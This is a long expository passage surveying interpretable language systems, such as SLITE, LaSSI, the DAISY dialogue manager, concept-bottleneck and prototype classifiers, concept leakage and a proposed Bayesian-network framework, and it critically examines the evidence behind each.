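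Torres-Moreno and colleagues call SLITE inherently interpretable. Its logistic regression is, since a person can study all 17 weights. The features are harder to interpret because nine of them come from similarities between word embeddings, and the score above is a tenth if one counts H. Several are entropies, which normally measure how uncertain a set of probabilities is, but SLITE applies the formula to similarity values that needn't add up to 1, so the result doesn't have that meaning. For one other feature, the paper's description and its formula leave out different groups of words.

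These features can also dominate a decision. SLITE correctly finds that "There is no man walking outside" contradicts "A man is walking outside". The largest contribution to that decision came from an entropy, even though the first sentence contains the word "no" and some features check for negation. Without the nine embedding features, SLITE is much closer to a glass box. Its accuracy falls by 3.2 points, or about 157 of the 4,906 pairs, but is still higher than MonaLog's.

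SLITE's mistakes differ from those of a rule system. Given "A woman in a red dress is putting away an instrument", it predicted with 99.5% confidence that she is playing the instrument. ConceptNet associates instruments with playing, and SLITE treated that association as a match in meaning. None of its features represents the fact that nobody plays an instrument while putting it away. A proof system without that fact would have answered "neutral", which is also wrong but less misleading.

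Developers can combine the two approaches, for example by keeping MonaLog's answer where it finds a proof or a contradiction and passing the remaining pairs to BERT. On a corrected version of SICK, this combination scored 86%, against 81.7% for MonaLog alone and 82.3% for SLITE. A user would get a readable proof for some answers and would know which answers came from the black box.

### Translating sentences into logic

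Fox, Bergami and Morgan (2025), in *Verified Language Processing with Hybrid Explainability*, present LaSSI, a system that translates whole sentences into logical formulas before comparing them. It parses a sentence, groups words that belong together and applies grammatical rules to label each part. For "Traffic is flowing in Newcastle city centre, on Saturdays", the result is roughly

flow(Traffic) [place: Newcastle, city centre; time: Saturdays]

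The labelling rules are in a separate file, along with facts such as which places are parts of others, so an editor can change either without modifying the program.

LaSSI then lists every combination of true and false for the basic statements in both sentences and discards the impossible ones. Its confidence score is the share of the remaining combinations making the premise true that also make the hypothesis true. A score of 1 means that the premise implies the hypothesis, 0 means that it contradicts the hypothesis, and anything in between means that it neither implies nor contradicts it.

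Suppose the premise is "It is raining and it is cold" and the hypothesis is "It is raining". The premise is true in one case, and the hypothesis is also true in that case, so the score is 1. In the other direction, "It is raining" is true in two cases, and it is also cold in one of them, so the score is 0.5. LaSSI gives the same two scores for a subtler example. "Newcastle has traffic but not in the city centre" implies "There is traffic but not in the Newcastle city centre", but the reverse scores 0.5, presumably because the traffic could be in another city.

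Fox and colleagues report that LaSSI outperformed six pretrained language models on three data sets, with a perfect score on the one about words like "and" and "not". The three sets contain only 27 sentences in total. Each sentence was paired with every sentence in its set, including itself, which produced 64, 36 and 169 pairs. The researchers assembled the sets themselves to test the abilities they had built into LaSSI.

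The rival models were also at a disadvantage. Most measure similarity, which is the same in both directions, and none had been trained to recognise contradictions. Fox and colleagues conclude that pretrained language models can't reason soundly about even simple logical sentences. Their experiments don't support this conclusion for today's LLMs, which they didn't test.

A user who disagrees with one of LaSSI's scores can inspect its intermediate steps to find the statement or relation responsible. Fox and colleagues admit that its explanations, which are largely truth tables, aren't intuitive. Like Odin, LaSSI relies on a trained parser, and it also needs a hand-built store of knowledge. Its scores on the traffic sentences fell when Fox and colleagues switched off the stage that recognises names and places.

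LaSSI's developers argue that existing data sets are unsuitable because they don't distinguish contradiction from mere lack of connection, but SICK has made that distinction since 2014. Running LaSSI on SICK's 4,906 test pairs would show how many ordinary sentences it can translate correctly and allow a direct comparison with MonaLog and SLITE.

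## Building a transparent dialogue system

A fact extractor can skip any sentence its rules don't match, but a dialogue system has to respond to whatever the user types. Researchers at Chalmers make this manageable by building task-oriented agents, which help with one job such as finding a hotel, rather than chatbots for casual conversation.

### Five principles

*The five Is*, a 2021 position paper by Mattias Wahde and Marco Virgolin, sets out five principles for such agents:

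- Interpretability: the agent reaches its answers through simple operations, such as finding, sorting and comparing records, that a developer can follow and correct.
- Inherent capability to explain: every operation comes with a plain-language description of itself, so the agent can give any user an account of how it reached an answer.
- Independent data: the agent keeps its facts apart from its procedures. A museum could take over another museum's guide by replacing only the facts.
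- Interactive learning: a person who can't program can teach the agent a new task by describing the steps in conversation.
- Inquisitiveness: the agent looks for gaps and possible generalisations, but stores nothing until the user agrees. If its records show that Mars has two moons, it might ask whether Venus has any.

Wahde and Virgolin divide a dialogue agent's work into interpreting the input, deciding on an answer and wording the output. They allow a black box to interpret the input if it maps the user's words to one of a fixed list of intentions and the agent asks for clarification when the match is imperfect. They also allow a black box to rephrase the finished answer without changing its meaning. They require the decision to consist of readable operations.

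One reason given for building transparent dialogue systems is a test in which GPT-3, OpenAI's LLM from 2020, advised a simulated patient with depression to commit suicide. An agent that fills in sentences written by its developers can't give such advice unless someone wrote it in. This guarantee weakens if a black-box model rephrases the answer, because the principles don't ensure that the new wording keeps the meaning.

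### The second largest city in France

The paper illustrates the decision stage with the question "which is the second largest city in France?" The agent answers in four steps:

1. Find all the cities in France.
2. Sort them in ascending order of population.
3. Take the second city on the list.
4. Return its name.

This returns the second smallest city, because ascending order puts the smallest first. The agent's explanation would include the words "ascending order", so a user surprised by the answer could find the faulty step. A developer could then fix it by changing one word.

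Someone who tested only the answers might miss the mistake. If the database contained just Paris, Marseille and Lyon, the second smallest city would also be the second largest, and the agent would correctly answer Marseille. If Nice were added, it would wrongly answer Lyon. The error in the second step is visible whichever cities the database contains.

Readability only helps if someone reads carefully, though. The preprint and the published version of *The five Is* both contain the mistake and repeat it in the agent's explanation and in a sample teaching conversation. In that conversation, the user tells the agent to sort in ascending order, and the agent responds "Understood." Interactive learning doesn't protect against this kind of mistake, because the agent adopts the steps without checking that they answer the question.

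The paper also suggests reusing the four steps on a bus to answer "What is the second stop after this?" That question needs ascending order, because the nearest stop should come first. If the two agents are to share a program, the developer must be able to set the sort direction.

*DAISY* (Wahde and Virgolin, 2022) uses a correct program but doesn't mention the earlier mistake. It changes the question to "Which is the largest city in France?", and the agent now sorts the cities in descending order and takes the first.

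### How DAISY works

DAISY is a dialogue manager, the part of an agent that determines what to answer. *A Dialogue manager for task-oriented agents based on dialogue building-blocks* (Wahde, 2019) introduced it with an agent for travel information. The 2022 version implements all five principles.

DAISY stores facts as records with labelled values. The record for Paris, for example, has the categories "city" and "capital" and a link to France. To answer the question about the largest city in France, DAISY matches the user's sentence to a stored pattern, which determines the operations to run. These find every city, keep the French ones, sort them, take the first and copy its name. DAISY then inserts the name into a stored output sentence. Some programs also branch. For example, when a user asks a restaurant's agent about vegetarian dishes, it counts them and chooses a different sentence if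 there are none.

The explanation uses the same settings as the operations. For example, a search for the category "city" produces the sentence "I retrieved all items in the city category". DAISY joins these sentences with words like "next" and "finally". The explanation is faithful as long as the developer described each operation correctly.

To teach DAISY, a user types something like "Let me teach you something" and then lists the steps using key phrases. "Consider all", followed by a category and a place, creates two search operations. The user ends with the question the steps are meant to answer. DAISY then looks for a way to generalise. If it has facts about Italy and Spain as well as France, it asks whether it may answer the question for any country. Agreeing saves the user a lot of teaching, but it would also extend any mistake in the steps to every country.

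### DAISY against two neural networks

Wahde and Virgolin compared DAISY with GPT-3 and with DF-Net, a neural network designed for task-oriented dialogue. They used two public data sets, one of requests to an in-car assistant about navigation, weather and appointments, and one of tourists' requests about hotels, restaurants and attractions.

They taught DAISY one request from each of these six categories. To handle other wordings, they added the Universal Sentence Encoder, a neural network that matched each new request to the most similar one DAISY had learned. Their principles allow this kind of black box.

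The smaller test had 90 requests, all of the kinds DAISY had learned. The larger test used the original data, though DAISY answered only the first request in each conversation. Precision and recall here refer to the details in the answers, such as names and times.

| Test (precision / recall, in %) | DF-Net | GPT-3 | DAISY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car assistant, learned kinds of request | 51.6 / 60.7 | 85.3 / 73.3 | 100 / 81.5 |
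| Tourism, learned kinds of request | 37.3 / 41.7 | 97.2 / 85.8 | 100 / 75.0 |
| Car assistant, original data | 68.3 / 57.6 | – | 92.3 / 32.1 |
| Tourism, original data | 29.6 / 42.2 | – | 86.5 / 20.5 |

DAISY's perfect precision on the smaller test isn't very informative because, as Wahde and Virgolin note, DAISY couldn't have included a wrong detail on those requests. The trade-off is clearer in the original data. For every 100 details the car assistant should have provided, DAISY gave 32 correct and about 3 wrong, while DF-Net gave 58 correct and 27 wrong.

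DAISY's recall on the original tourism data may be even lower than the table shows. The paper gives 20.5% for both recall and the F1 score, which is impossible with a precision of 86.5%. If 20.5% is really the F1 score, recall was only about 12%.

DAISY's recall was low largely because it had learned so little. It could give the time of an appointment, for instance, but left out the date and the other people attending because its one example didn't include them. More teaching would help, though the experiment doesn't show how much DAISY would need to match DF-Net.

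The systems also made different kinds of mistakes. DF-Net put details in the wrong places, answering a question about Friday's weather with "It will be DownTown Chicago on Friday in Monday". GPT-3 sometimes copied an answer from the examples in its prompt, so a user who wanted the address of one place got the address of another.

DAISY's most revealing mistake came when a user asked for an Indian restaurant in the north. It replied that it didn't understand when details had to match exactly. When approximate matches were allowed, the sentence encoder took the word "restaurant" to mean a place called Restaurant Alimentum, and DAISY described its modern European cuisine. Every readable step correctly processed the misinterpreted request. DAISY's explanation could have exposed the mix-up, and Wahde and Virgolin suggest that the agent ask for confirmation when a match is weak.

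DAISY needed only 15 kinds of operation for all six categories, and the first three examples required all 15. Wahde and Virgolin expect the number to grow very slowly as agents take on more tasks. That may be true of looking up information, but six similar categories are little evidence about tasks such as negotiating or giving advice.

### Non-expert users and a robot

In *Interactive Problem-Solving with Humanoid Robots and Non-Expert Users* (2025), Erol Barkana, Wahde and Suvanto tested DAISY with 25 university students. Each student played a doctor planning a patient's day, with times for waking up, meals and exercise. They did this once by typing to DAISY and once by speaking to NAO, a 58 cm tall humanoid robot that passed their words to DAISY and read out the replies. Half the students started with the robot.

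The students rated the robot version at 73.1 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire and the typed version at 68.8. A score of about 68 is the usual threshold for acceptable usability. Eighteen students preferred the robot, although it took an average of 8.8 minutes, compared with 6.3 for the typed version. Most of the others disliked speaking to the system or got frustrated when it misheard them. The robot version added both a body and speech, so the experiment can't show which of the two the students liked.

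Each student followed one of five prepared dialogues, so the ratings show that they found DAISY reasonably pleasant to use, but not that it could handle whatever else they might have said.

A second study addressed that problem more directly. DAISY now matches input with patterns that include optional words and lists of synonyms. Suppose a pattern for "I want to make a daily schedule for a patient" allows three words for "want", nine for "make" and three for "schedule", and makes "daily" optional. The pattern covers 3 × 9 × 3 × 2 = 162 sentences, and anyone can read the list. An equally readable store of related words and phrases helps with further paraphrases.

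To see how many patterns an agent would need, the researchers asked 24 other people to each write five versions of the scheduling dialogue. Most sentences about waking up resembled "he wakes up at 6", and one pattern could cover both these and variants such as "he usually wakes up at 6". A few more patterns handled forms such as "set wake up at 6".

Erol Barkana and colleagues conclude that a small set of patterns can handle most of what users say in a narrow task. They based this on inspecting the sentences and did not report what share DAISY would have matched. They also left out statements with several answers and corrections, which real users often make. Other sentences required some reasoning. "He should eat at 12" means lunch without using the word, and "he needs to start the day quite early, 7:15" could refer to waking up or to the first activity.

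### Keeping track of a conversation

The agents in the 2022 comparison handled one request at a time. DAISY can store the current topic, but users couldn't yet teach it to handle follow-up questions. Researchers at the University of Gothenburg use the information-state approach, which is designed for longer exchanges. A system built this way keeps a structured record of the conversation, including its plan, the facts both sides have established and a stack of unresolved questions. Explicit rules update the record after each contribution and determine what the system does next.

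Maraev, Berman and Larsson (2025), in *Combining Information State Update, Harel Statecharts and LLMs*, use the example of finding the room for a lecture. The system works through the request as follows:

1. A student asks where a lecture is. The system adds this question to the stack and loads a plan to find out the course and the day and then look up the room.
2. The system asks which course the student means, and this question goes on top of the stack.
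3. The student names a course. The system treats the reply as an answer to the top question, stores it as an established fact and removes the question.
4. The system finds out the day in the same way, looks up the room and answers the student's original question.

The reply "Tuesday" means little by itself, but here it answers the question at the top of the stack. If the system misinterprets a reply, a developer can open the record and see which question the system applied it to.

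The rules for asking and answering are the same for every subject, so a developer only needs to supply the plans and facts for a new task. Maraev and colleagues propose having an LLM draft these in advance. Explicit rules then control the live conversation, and a person can correct a bad plan before any user encounters it. An LLM could also interpret what users type, but that would bring back the risk of misunderstandings like the one about the Indian restaurant.

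Two of the three researchers also work for Talkamatic, a Swedish company that offers a commercial tool based on this approach. Their paper demonstrates the design on small examples and leaves measurement for later, so it has no figures to compare with DAISY's.

### Answering "what do you base that on?"

DAISY explains an answer by listing its steps, much as MYCIN, a medical program from the 1970s, traced the rules behind a diagnosis. Such a list suits a question about cities, but a patient who asks why surgery is likely to help wants a reason rather than a list of multiplications.

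Berman (2026) began the doctoral thesis *What do you base that conclusion on?*, written at the University of Gothenburg, with how people answer such questions. In one of 12 medical dialogues, a doctor justified a chest X-ray by pointing out that the patient's blood oxygen was slightly low. The doctor didn't state the general rule that low oxygen can be a reason to examine the lungs, which the patient could infer. People in these dialogues often explained themselves by giving only a particular fact or only a general rule.

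Berman's method extracts both kinds of reason, facts and rules, from linear and related models. Suppose a model of satisfaction with back surgery gives back pain a weight of −0.1, and the average patient's pain is 6 out of 10. For a patient with a pain level of 4, back pain contributes −0.1 × (4 − 6) = +0.2 to the model's score relative to the average patient. The extracted fact is that the patient has relatively mild back pain, and the rule is that the model associates milder pain with a higher chance of satisfaction.

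A listener who hears only the fact will probably infer that severe pain would have counted against surgery. Berman proves that such inferences are correct for these models, because each feature has its own weight and always pushes the prediction in the same direction. In a black-box model, the effect of pain might reverse for older patients, and the same short explanation would mislead the listener.

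Four orthopaedic surgeons, one of them a collaborator on the research, tried a tool that displayed these reasons. One surgeon wrote an explanation for an imaginary patient that matched how the model worked. Another asked whether satisfaction rises or falls steadily with age, as the model assumed. Berman checked and found a slight curve with a peak at about 35. The surgeon had spotted a simplification in the model from its explanation alone. Four people are too few to show how often this would happen.

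The thesis also presents BKOS, a set of information-state rules for conversations about such predictions. If a user asks why surgery is advisable, BKOS can answer that the patient will probably be satisfied. If the user asks why again, it can cite the patient's mild back pain, then add the low level of disability if the user seems ready for more. If the user asks why the chance of satisfaction is low when the model predicts a high one, BKOS corrects the user. If the user asks which of the patient's other illnesses matter and the model has no such information, BKOS says it doesn't know.

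BKOS has so far demonstrated these abilities only in automated tests, which supply each question as a logical formula instead of an ordinary sentence. Another program would have to do the difficult work of interpreting ordinary sentences, and Berman hasn't yet tested BKOS with users.

Berman suggests using an LLM to interpret the user's input but is wary of using one to phrase the replies. An LLM could change "I associate mild back pain with satisfaction", which describes the model, to "mild back pain is associated with satisfaction", which is a claim about patients in general and might be false. Wahde and Virgolin treat rephrasing as a fairly safe job for a black box, but this example suggests that it needs checking too.

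### What these systems can talk about

DAISY's agents can find, filter, sort and count the facts they store. Information-state systems can also collect missing details over several turns, and BKOS can give reasons for a prediction and indicate when it lacks an answer. A current LLM assistant can do most of this, and can also follow unexpected wording, switch subjects and discuss things nobody prepared it for. No readable system described here comes close to that range, and Erol Barkana and colleagues accept that DAISY isn't a direct competitor to LLM chatbots. Wahde and Virgolin's results against GPT-3 are weak evidence of how DAISY would compare with today's models.

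The advantage of a system like DAISY is that its owner can list in advance everything it can do. A hospital could reasonably use one to tell patients when their appointments are. If a patient asked whether to take a painkiller beforehand, the agent would reply that it didn't understand, unless someone had prepared an answer. That is safer than bad advice, but the patient still needs an answer and may well ask an LLM instead.

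An LLM could widen the range of readable agents by writing their programs. *The five Is* allows developers to build an agent with opaque methods, as long as the finished agent is readable. An LLM that drafted search and sort steps for people to check in advance would meet this condition. One that wrote a new program for each question would meet it only partly, because the steps would be readable but nobody would have read them before the user got the answer.

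## Transparent decisions on features that a neural network supplies

Besides drafting a readable model's program, a neural network can supply its inputs. The network turns a text into quantities that a person can name, such as how favourable a review is about the food, and a readable model makes the decision from them. This is a compromise, because people can follow only part of the calculation. Which part depends on the design:

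| Design | What a person can follow | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| LLM used only in training (Aug-imodels) | Every decision | Why a phrase has its weight |
| Concept bottleneck | How concept scores add up to a decision | How the network scored each concept |
| Concept bottleneck with new weights for each text (LICEM) | The final sum | The scores and the weights |
| Prototype classifier | How similarities to example sentences add up | Why two phrases count as similar |
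| Bayesian network with an LLM as reader (proposed) | The reasoning from facts to conclusion | How the LLM found the facts |

### Removing the LLM after training

In *Augmenting interpretable models with large language models during training*, a 2023 paper from Microsoft Research and Berkeley, Singh, Askari and colleagues use a language model to build a readable classifier and then remove it. They call the results Aug-imodels. The linear version, Aug-Linear, runs every n-gram in the training texts through BERT separately to get an embedding. It adds up the embeddings of the n-grams in each text and fits a linear model to the sums. The weight of any n-gram is then

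weight = w · φ(n-gram)

where φ is the n-gram's embedding and w is the list of numbers learned in training. The dot product is a single number, so a developer can calculate it once for every n-gram, save the list and switch BERT off. From then on the classifier looks up weights and adds them, just like a plain n-gram classifier.

With BERT, phrases with similar meanings get similar weights, even if some are rare. Singh and colleagues trained one model on single words and two-word phrases, then used it to calculate weights for three-word phrases such as "not very amusing". These weights had a rank correlation of 0.71 with people's ratings of the phrases, compared with 0.49 for the weights of an ordinary classifier trained directly on three-word phrases. However, calculating a weight for a phrase that isn't on the list requires running BERT again, so a developer who wants to avoid this has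 to ignore new phrases.

Across four data sets of film reviews, financial news and tweets, Aug-Linear had an average accuracy of 87.7%. The best plain n-gram model reached 83.4%, and BERT, after further training on each task, reached 92.9%. Aug-Linear closed a little less than half of the gap between them. It also beat GPT-3 on the news and the tweets, where GPT-3 scored only 39.6% and 45.1%. Guessing between Aug-Linear's two classes would give about 50%, so the two models were probably not tested on the same task.

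A developer can also combine the models. When Aug-Linear handled the half of the texts it was most confident about and BERT handled the rest, accuracy was only about half a percentage point lower than with BERT alone.

Aug-Tree applies the same idea to decision trees. For each check, training finds a useful phrase, such as "not good", and GPT-3 suggests 100 similar ones. The algorithm drops any suggestion that makes the check less accurate, which might leave "bad", "poor" and "dull". The finished tree only looks for these phrases. It was less accurate than the linear models, but its phrase lists are easy to read and edit.

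Aug-Linear's weights are harder to investigate than those of a plain classifier. A phrase's weight depends both on the training texts that contain the phrase and on where BERT placed it among its embeddings, and nobody can look up why BERT placed it there.

### Scoring named concepts

A concept bottleneck keeps the network in use but makes every prediction pass through named quantities. Ludan, Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable-by-Design Text Understanding with Iteratively Generated Concept Bottleneck*, had GPT-4 both choose the concepts and score them. Their Text Bottleneck Model (TBM) works as follows:

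1. Start with no concepts, and find training texts that the current model gets wrong.
2. Show these to GPT-4 and ask for a new concept that would separate them.
3. Have GPT-4 answer a fixed question about the concept for each text, and convert the answer to +1, −1 or 0.
4. Fit a linear model to the scores, and keep the concept only if the predictions improve enough.
5. Repeat for 30 rounds.

Suppose the only concepts so far are atmosphere and food quality. A three-star review that praises both but complains about a short menu gets the same scores as a five-star review that praises everything. GPT-4 might then propose "menu variety", which separates the two reviews. GPT-4 also quotes the words that each score is based on, so a user can check the score against the review.

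Ludan and colleagues tested the method on 12 data sets, mostly with 250 texts for training and 250 for testing. Nine of them were classification tasks:

| Model | Three sentiment tasks | Six other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes (readable) | 64.3% | 49.4% |
| BERT | 79.1% | 67.1% |
| GPT-4 shown up to 10 examples | 84.0% | 76.5% |
| TBM | 89.6% | 74.5% |
| GPT-3.5 trained on the task | 90.0% | 82.3% |

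Only GPT-4 processes the text in a TBM, so the comparison with GPT-4 is the fairest measure of how much the bottleneck reduces performance. On most tasks the reduction was small. The TBM's lead on sentiment came entirely from a collection of poems, and the two scored within a point of each other on film and product reviews. The TBM did much worse at detecting fake news, scoring 75.5% against 84.2% for GPT-4 and 95.0% for GPT-3.5. Naive Bayes scored low partly because the training sets were tiny, and readable n-gram classifiers need far more examples.

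The scores also varied in quality. GPT-4's answers matched people's 82.4% of the time on average for restaurant reviews, but only 57.1% of the time for news articles. For the news concept "fact checking", GPT-4 asserted that articles could be fact-checked even though it had no access to any outside source. A linear model that uses such a score is still readable, even though the score is nearly meaningless.

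*Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models* (2025), a paper on recognising hate speech and replies to it, uses simple adjectives as concepts because LLMs can judge those well.

Another obstacle is that a TBM with 30 concepts needs 30 answers from an LLM for every new text. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) attributes the small test sets to this expense and trains a network to score the concepts instead. Its abstract describes the resulting classifiers as competitive with black-box models and sometimes better. The paper also puts concept layers inside text generators.

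### Letting the weights change

A linear model gives each concept the same weight in every text, which can be wrong. A patient's favourable review of a drug might mention side effects only to add that most other drugs cause them too. A linear model with a negative weight for side effects could label this review negative.

De Santis, Bich and colleagues (2025), in *Linearly-interpretable concept embedding models for text analysis*, deal with this by having a neural network choose new weights for each text. Their model, LICEM, calculates

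score = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + b

where each c is a concept score. The network derives the weights w and the constant b from embeddings of the concepts in that particular text. For the drug review, it can give "side effects" a weight close to zero.

In the version below, Mixtral, an open-weight LLM, scored the concepts without human labels. The black box was a small neural network trained on Mixtral's embeddings of the texts.

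| Task | Fixed weights | LICEM | Black box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | 82.7% | 89.6% | 88.8% |
| IMDb film reviews | 85.0% | 88.4% | 86.9% |
| Types of question (TREC-50) | 45.7% | 80.0% | 86.3% |
| Requests to a bank (Banking-77) | 7.9% | 89.3% | 91.8% |
| Requests in 151 classes (CLINC-OOS) | 12.4% | 76.9% | 85.1% |

LICEM matches the black box on reviews but does worse on tasks with many classes. It was hardly necessary for the film reviews, since Suvanto's n-gram classifier reached 89.5% on IMDb without a neural network. Mixtral itself scored 95.1% when De Santis and colleagues prompted it directly for the answer.

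The results for bank requests show a more serious problem. Mixtral gave every bottleneck in this comparison the same concept scores. A linear model, a decision tree and even a neural network that used only those scores classified less than 9% of the requests correctly, while LICEM classified 89.3% correctly. The extra 80 points can't come from the concept scores, so they must come from the weights and the constant, which the network sets by a calculation nobody can follow. A user can therefore check the sum for a bank request without learning much about why the request was put in its class.

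The explanations are more credible for restaurant reviews, where the scores alone are enough for 83% accuracy. When De Santis and colleagues replaced the predicted scores for these reviews with human labels, LICEM's accuracy rose, so the scores do affect its decisions. But an editor who sees the weight of "service" in one review can't predict its weight in the next, so LICEM fails the editing test that a plain linear classifier passes.

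### Comparing a text with examples

A prototype classifier explains a decision by pointing to similar sentences from its training data. Early versions, such as ProSeNet and ProtoryNet, compared whole texts or sentences. *Advancing Interpretability in Text Classification through Prototype Learning* (Wei and Zhu, 2024) presents ProtoLens, which compares shorter phrases, so it can treat praise and criticism in one sentence separately.

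Each prototype in ProtoLens is an embedding that training keeps close to those of some representative sentences. For each prototype, the model finds the most relevant phrase in the new text and measures how similar the two are. Logistic regression multiplies each similarity by a weight and adds up the results. One film review had these three strongest matches:

| Phrase in the review | One of the prototype's example sentences | Similarity × weight |
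|---|---|---|
| "highly entertaining flick" | "This is a very entertaining film with lots of comedy" | 0.708 × 0.985 = 0.70 |
| "some great actors playing these characters" | "The acting by all of these actors is very good" | 0.730 × 0.931 = 0.68 |
| "crime comedy that's often very funny" | "Some of the comedy parts are really funny" | 0.549 × 0.247 = 0.14 |

Together they add about 1.5 to the score, and the model labelled the review positive. Anyone can repeat the multiplication and judge whether the matches make sense, but the similarities come from a neural network. In a negative review, ProtoLens matched "ended up watching it the whole 2 hours" to "I had to force myself to sit through it" with a similarity of 0.676. It gave only 0.657 to a much clearer match, between a complaint about cheap special effects and a prototype about poor special effects. A reader can notice that these scores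 look odd but can't find the cause.

ProtoLens scored 90.3% on IMDb reviews and between 93.1% and 96.3% on four other collections of reviews. It scored higher than MPNet, a neural network without prototypes, on all five. But MPNet seems to have been a weak baseline on IMDb, where it scored 84.6% and a simple word-count model scored 87.7%. Other neural networks have reached 96.5%.

Concept-based and prototype-based methods are starting to merge. *Adaptive Concept Discovery for Interpretable Few-Shot Text Classification* (Zheng, Liu and Chen, 2026) classifies texts only by their similarity to concepts, which lets the method work with very few training examples.

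### Concept leakage

A concept score can contain information beyond the concept it is named for. Researchers call this leakage, and it undermines the explanation even if every step after the score is readable.

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using concepts such as the tumour's grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, but no concept covers that. During training, the network may learn to encode signs of spread in the score for grade, because this makes its recommendations more accurate. A doctor who then corrects the grade would unknowingly change the information about spread as well.

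Decimal scores make this easy. Suppose that half of all restaurant reviews mention noise, and that mentioning it has nothing to do with whether the review is favourable. A network could produce these scores for "mentions noise":

| | Favourable | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions noise | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Doesn't mention noise | 0.11 | 0.10 |

Every score is correct when rounded to yes or no. But the second decimal place reveals the verdict, so a decision tree that used only this "noise" score could classify every review perfectly.

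Parisini and colleagues measure this with a concepts-task leakage score. *CBM-Bench* (2026) uses the following form:

leakage = max(0, [I(ĉ, y) − I(c, y)] / H(y))

Here y is the correct answer, c is the true value of the concept and ĉ is the network's score for it. H(y) is the uncertainty about the answer, and I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If favourable and unfavourable reviews are equally common, H(y) is 1 bit. Knowing the true noise label reduces this uncertainty by 0 bits and knowing the network's score reduces it by 1 bit, so the leakage is 1, the maximum.

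Accuracy figures don't reveal leakage, as *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out, so evaluators have to test for it. That paper trains one linear classifier on the true concept labels and another on the predicted scores. If the second does better, the scores contain information that the labels don't. This test needs correct concept labels, which few text collections have. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) shuffles the concept labels among the examples and retrains the whole model. The labels are then useless, so a model that still gets the right answers must be passing other information through the concept layer.

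A low leakage score doesn't prove that a model bases its decisions on its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs on images and found average leakage of 0.052 for a plain bottleneck and 0.098 for one that uses concept embeddings. A third design scored almost zero, but only because it predicted the answer directly from the image and not from its concepts. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) counts such side channels as a form of leakage. LICEM's changing weights also look like a side channel, at least for the bank requests.

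The simplest remedy for leakage is to train the concept scorer without showing it the final answers and to round its scores to yes or no. Parisini and colleagues treat such models as free of leakage by definition. This lowers accuracy if the list of concepts is incomplete, and it is less reliable when an LLM does the scoring, because an LLM could answer "yes" to "is the food good?" just because the review sounds cheerful, and rounding wouldn't remove that influence. A readable sum also explains very little if one of its concepts amounts to asking for the final answer, as about 15% of GPT-4's proposed concepts did in a study by Ludan and colleagues.

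### An LLM reads, a Bayesian network reasons

The designs so far learn from data how to combine their inputs. In benefit decisions, the law already states which conditions matter. Leonelli therefore proposes that experts write the reasoning part themselves as a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables with probabilities that describe how each depends on others. Leonelli calls this design the Glassbox Framework. It is unrelated to the Delft chat system called Glassbox.

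The process would go as follows:

1. Legal and subject experts choose the variables, the links and the starting probabilities.
2. An LLM reads an applicant's file and proposes a value for each variable, such as "unemployed".
3. The network checks whether the values fit together. If they don't, it sends the LLM back to the relevant documents with a narrower question.
4. Once the values are consistent, the network calculates the probability that the applicant is eligible.
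5. Another LLM puts the result into words.

The LLM's readings are uncertain, so each enters the calculation as a likelihood ratio, which measures how many times more likely the LLM is to report something when it is true than when it is false.

In this example with invented numbers, applicants qualify if they are unemployed and have no regular income. Of all applicants, 70% are unemployed. Among the unemployed, 10% have a regular income, and among the employed, 95% do. The LLM first reports "unemployed", with a likelihood ratio of 8, and then "regular income", with a ratio of 6. Each reading multiplies the rows that agree with it by its ratio. In the last column, a second look at the bank statements replaces the income reading with "no regular income", at a ratio of 10.

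| | Start | "Unemployed" | "Regular income" | After second look |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployed, no income | 0.630 | 5.040 | 5.040 | 50.400 |
| Unemployed, income | 0.070 | 0.560 | 3.360 | 0.560 |
| Employed, no income | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.150 |
| Employed, income | 0.285 | 0.285 | 1.710 | 0.285 |
| Total | 1.000 | 5.900 | 10.125 | 51.395 |
| Chance of qualifying (first row ÷ total) | 63% | 85% | 50% | 98% |

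The two original readings conflict, because few unemployed applicants have a regular income, and the chance of qualifying drops to 50%. It would have dropped to zero if the system had treated "regular income" as certain. The likelihood ratios allow for a mistake in the readings, and the system can use the conflict to decide where to look for one.

Leonelli illustrates the idea with a similar applicant. After a second look at income, the probabilities are 0.91 for being unemployed, 0.83 for having no income, 0.97 for residency and 0.88 for having paid enough contributions. The probability of eligibility is 0.87. If the law requires all four conditions, this figure is too high, because the probability of meeting all four can't exceed the lowest of them, 0.83. Either the network allows exceptions or the figures are only illustrative. An outsider can at least spot the discrepancy and ask about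 it, which would be impossible if an LLM gave only its verdict.

Nobody has tested the framework, and Leonelli says plainly that the paper doesn't claim to have built it. It lists five unsolved problems:

- Matching language to variables. The same fact can appear in many wordings, and the same wording can mean different things in different files.
- Building a network that fits the law as well as the data. Past decisions may have applied the law wrongly.
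- Turning an LLM's output into valid likelihood ratios. An LLM's probabilities are about the next token, not about whether someone is unemployed.
- Deciding who may write, check and change the network, and how people can contest it.
- Reusing work from one field in another without starting again.

Without a solution to the third problem, the ratios of 8 and 6 in the example would be guesses. A developer could estimate them by comparing the LLM's readings with a few thousand files that people have checked, but the estimates might not hold for unusual applicants.

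### When the network misreads the text

The main objection to all designs that keep a neural network is that they can fail by reasoning correctly from a misread text, as DAISY did with the Indian restaurant. Leonelli concedes that this can happen systematically and that the Bayesian network's structure would not reveal it. A clear record of the reasoning may even make the wrong answer seem more authoritative.

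Small error rates also add up. If an LLM gets each reading right 82.4% of the time, as GPT-4 did on restaurant reviews, and the errors are independent, it gets all four readings right only 46% of the time. Many of these errors, though not all, would change the decision when the law requires all four conditions.

Sending inconsistent readings back to the LLM catches some of these errors but may introduce others. In the example, the reading for an applicant who is unemployed but does have a regular income would also be sent back. If the LLM then changed its correct reading to "no regular income", the conflict would disappear and the system would report a 98% chance of qualifying. The check favours typical cases, so people in unusual situations are most at risk of such errors.

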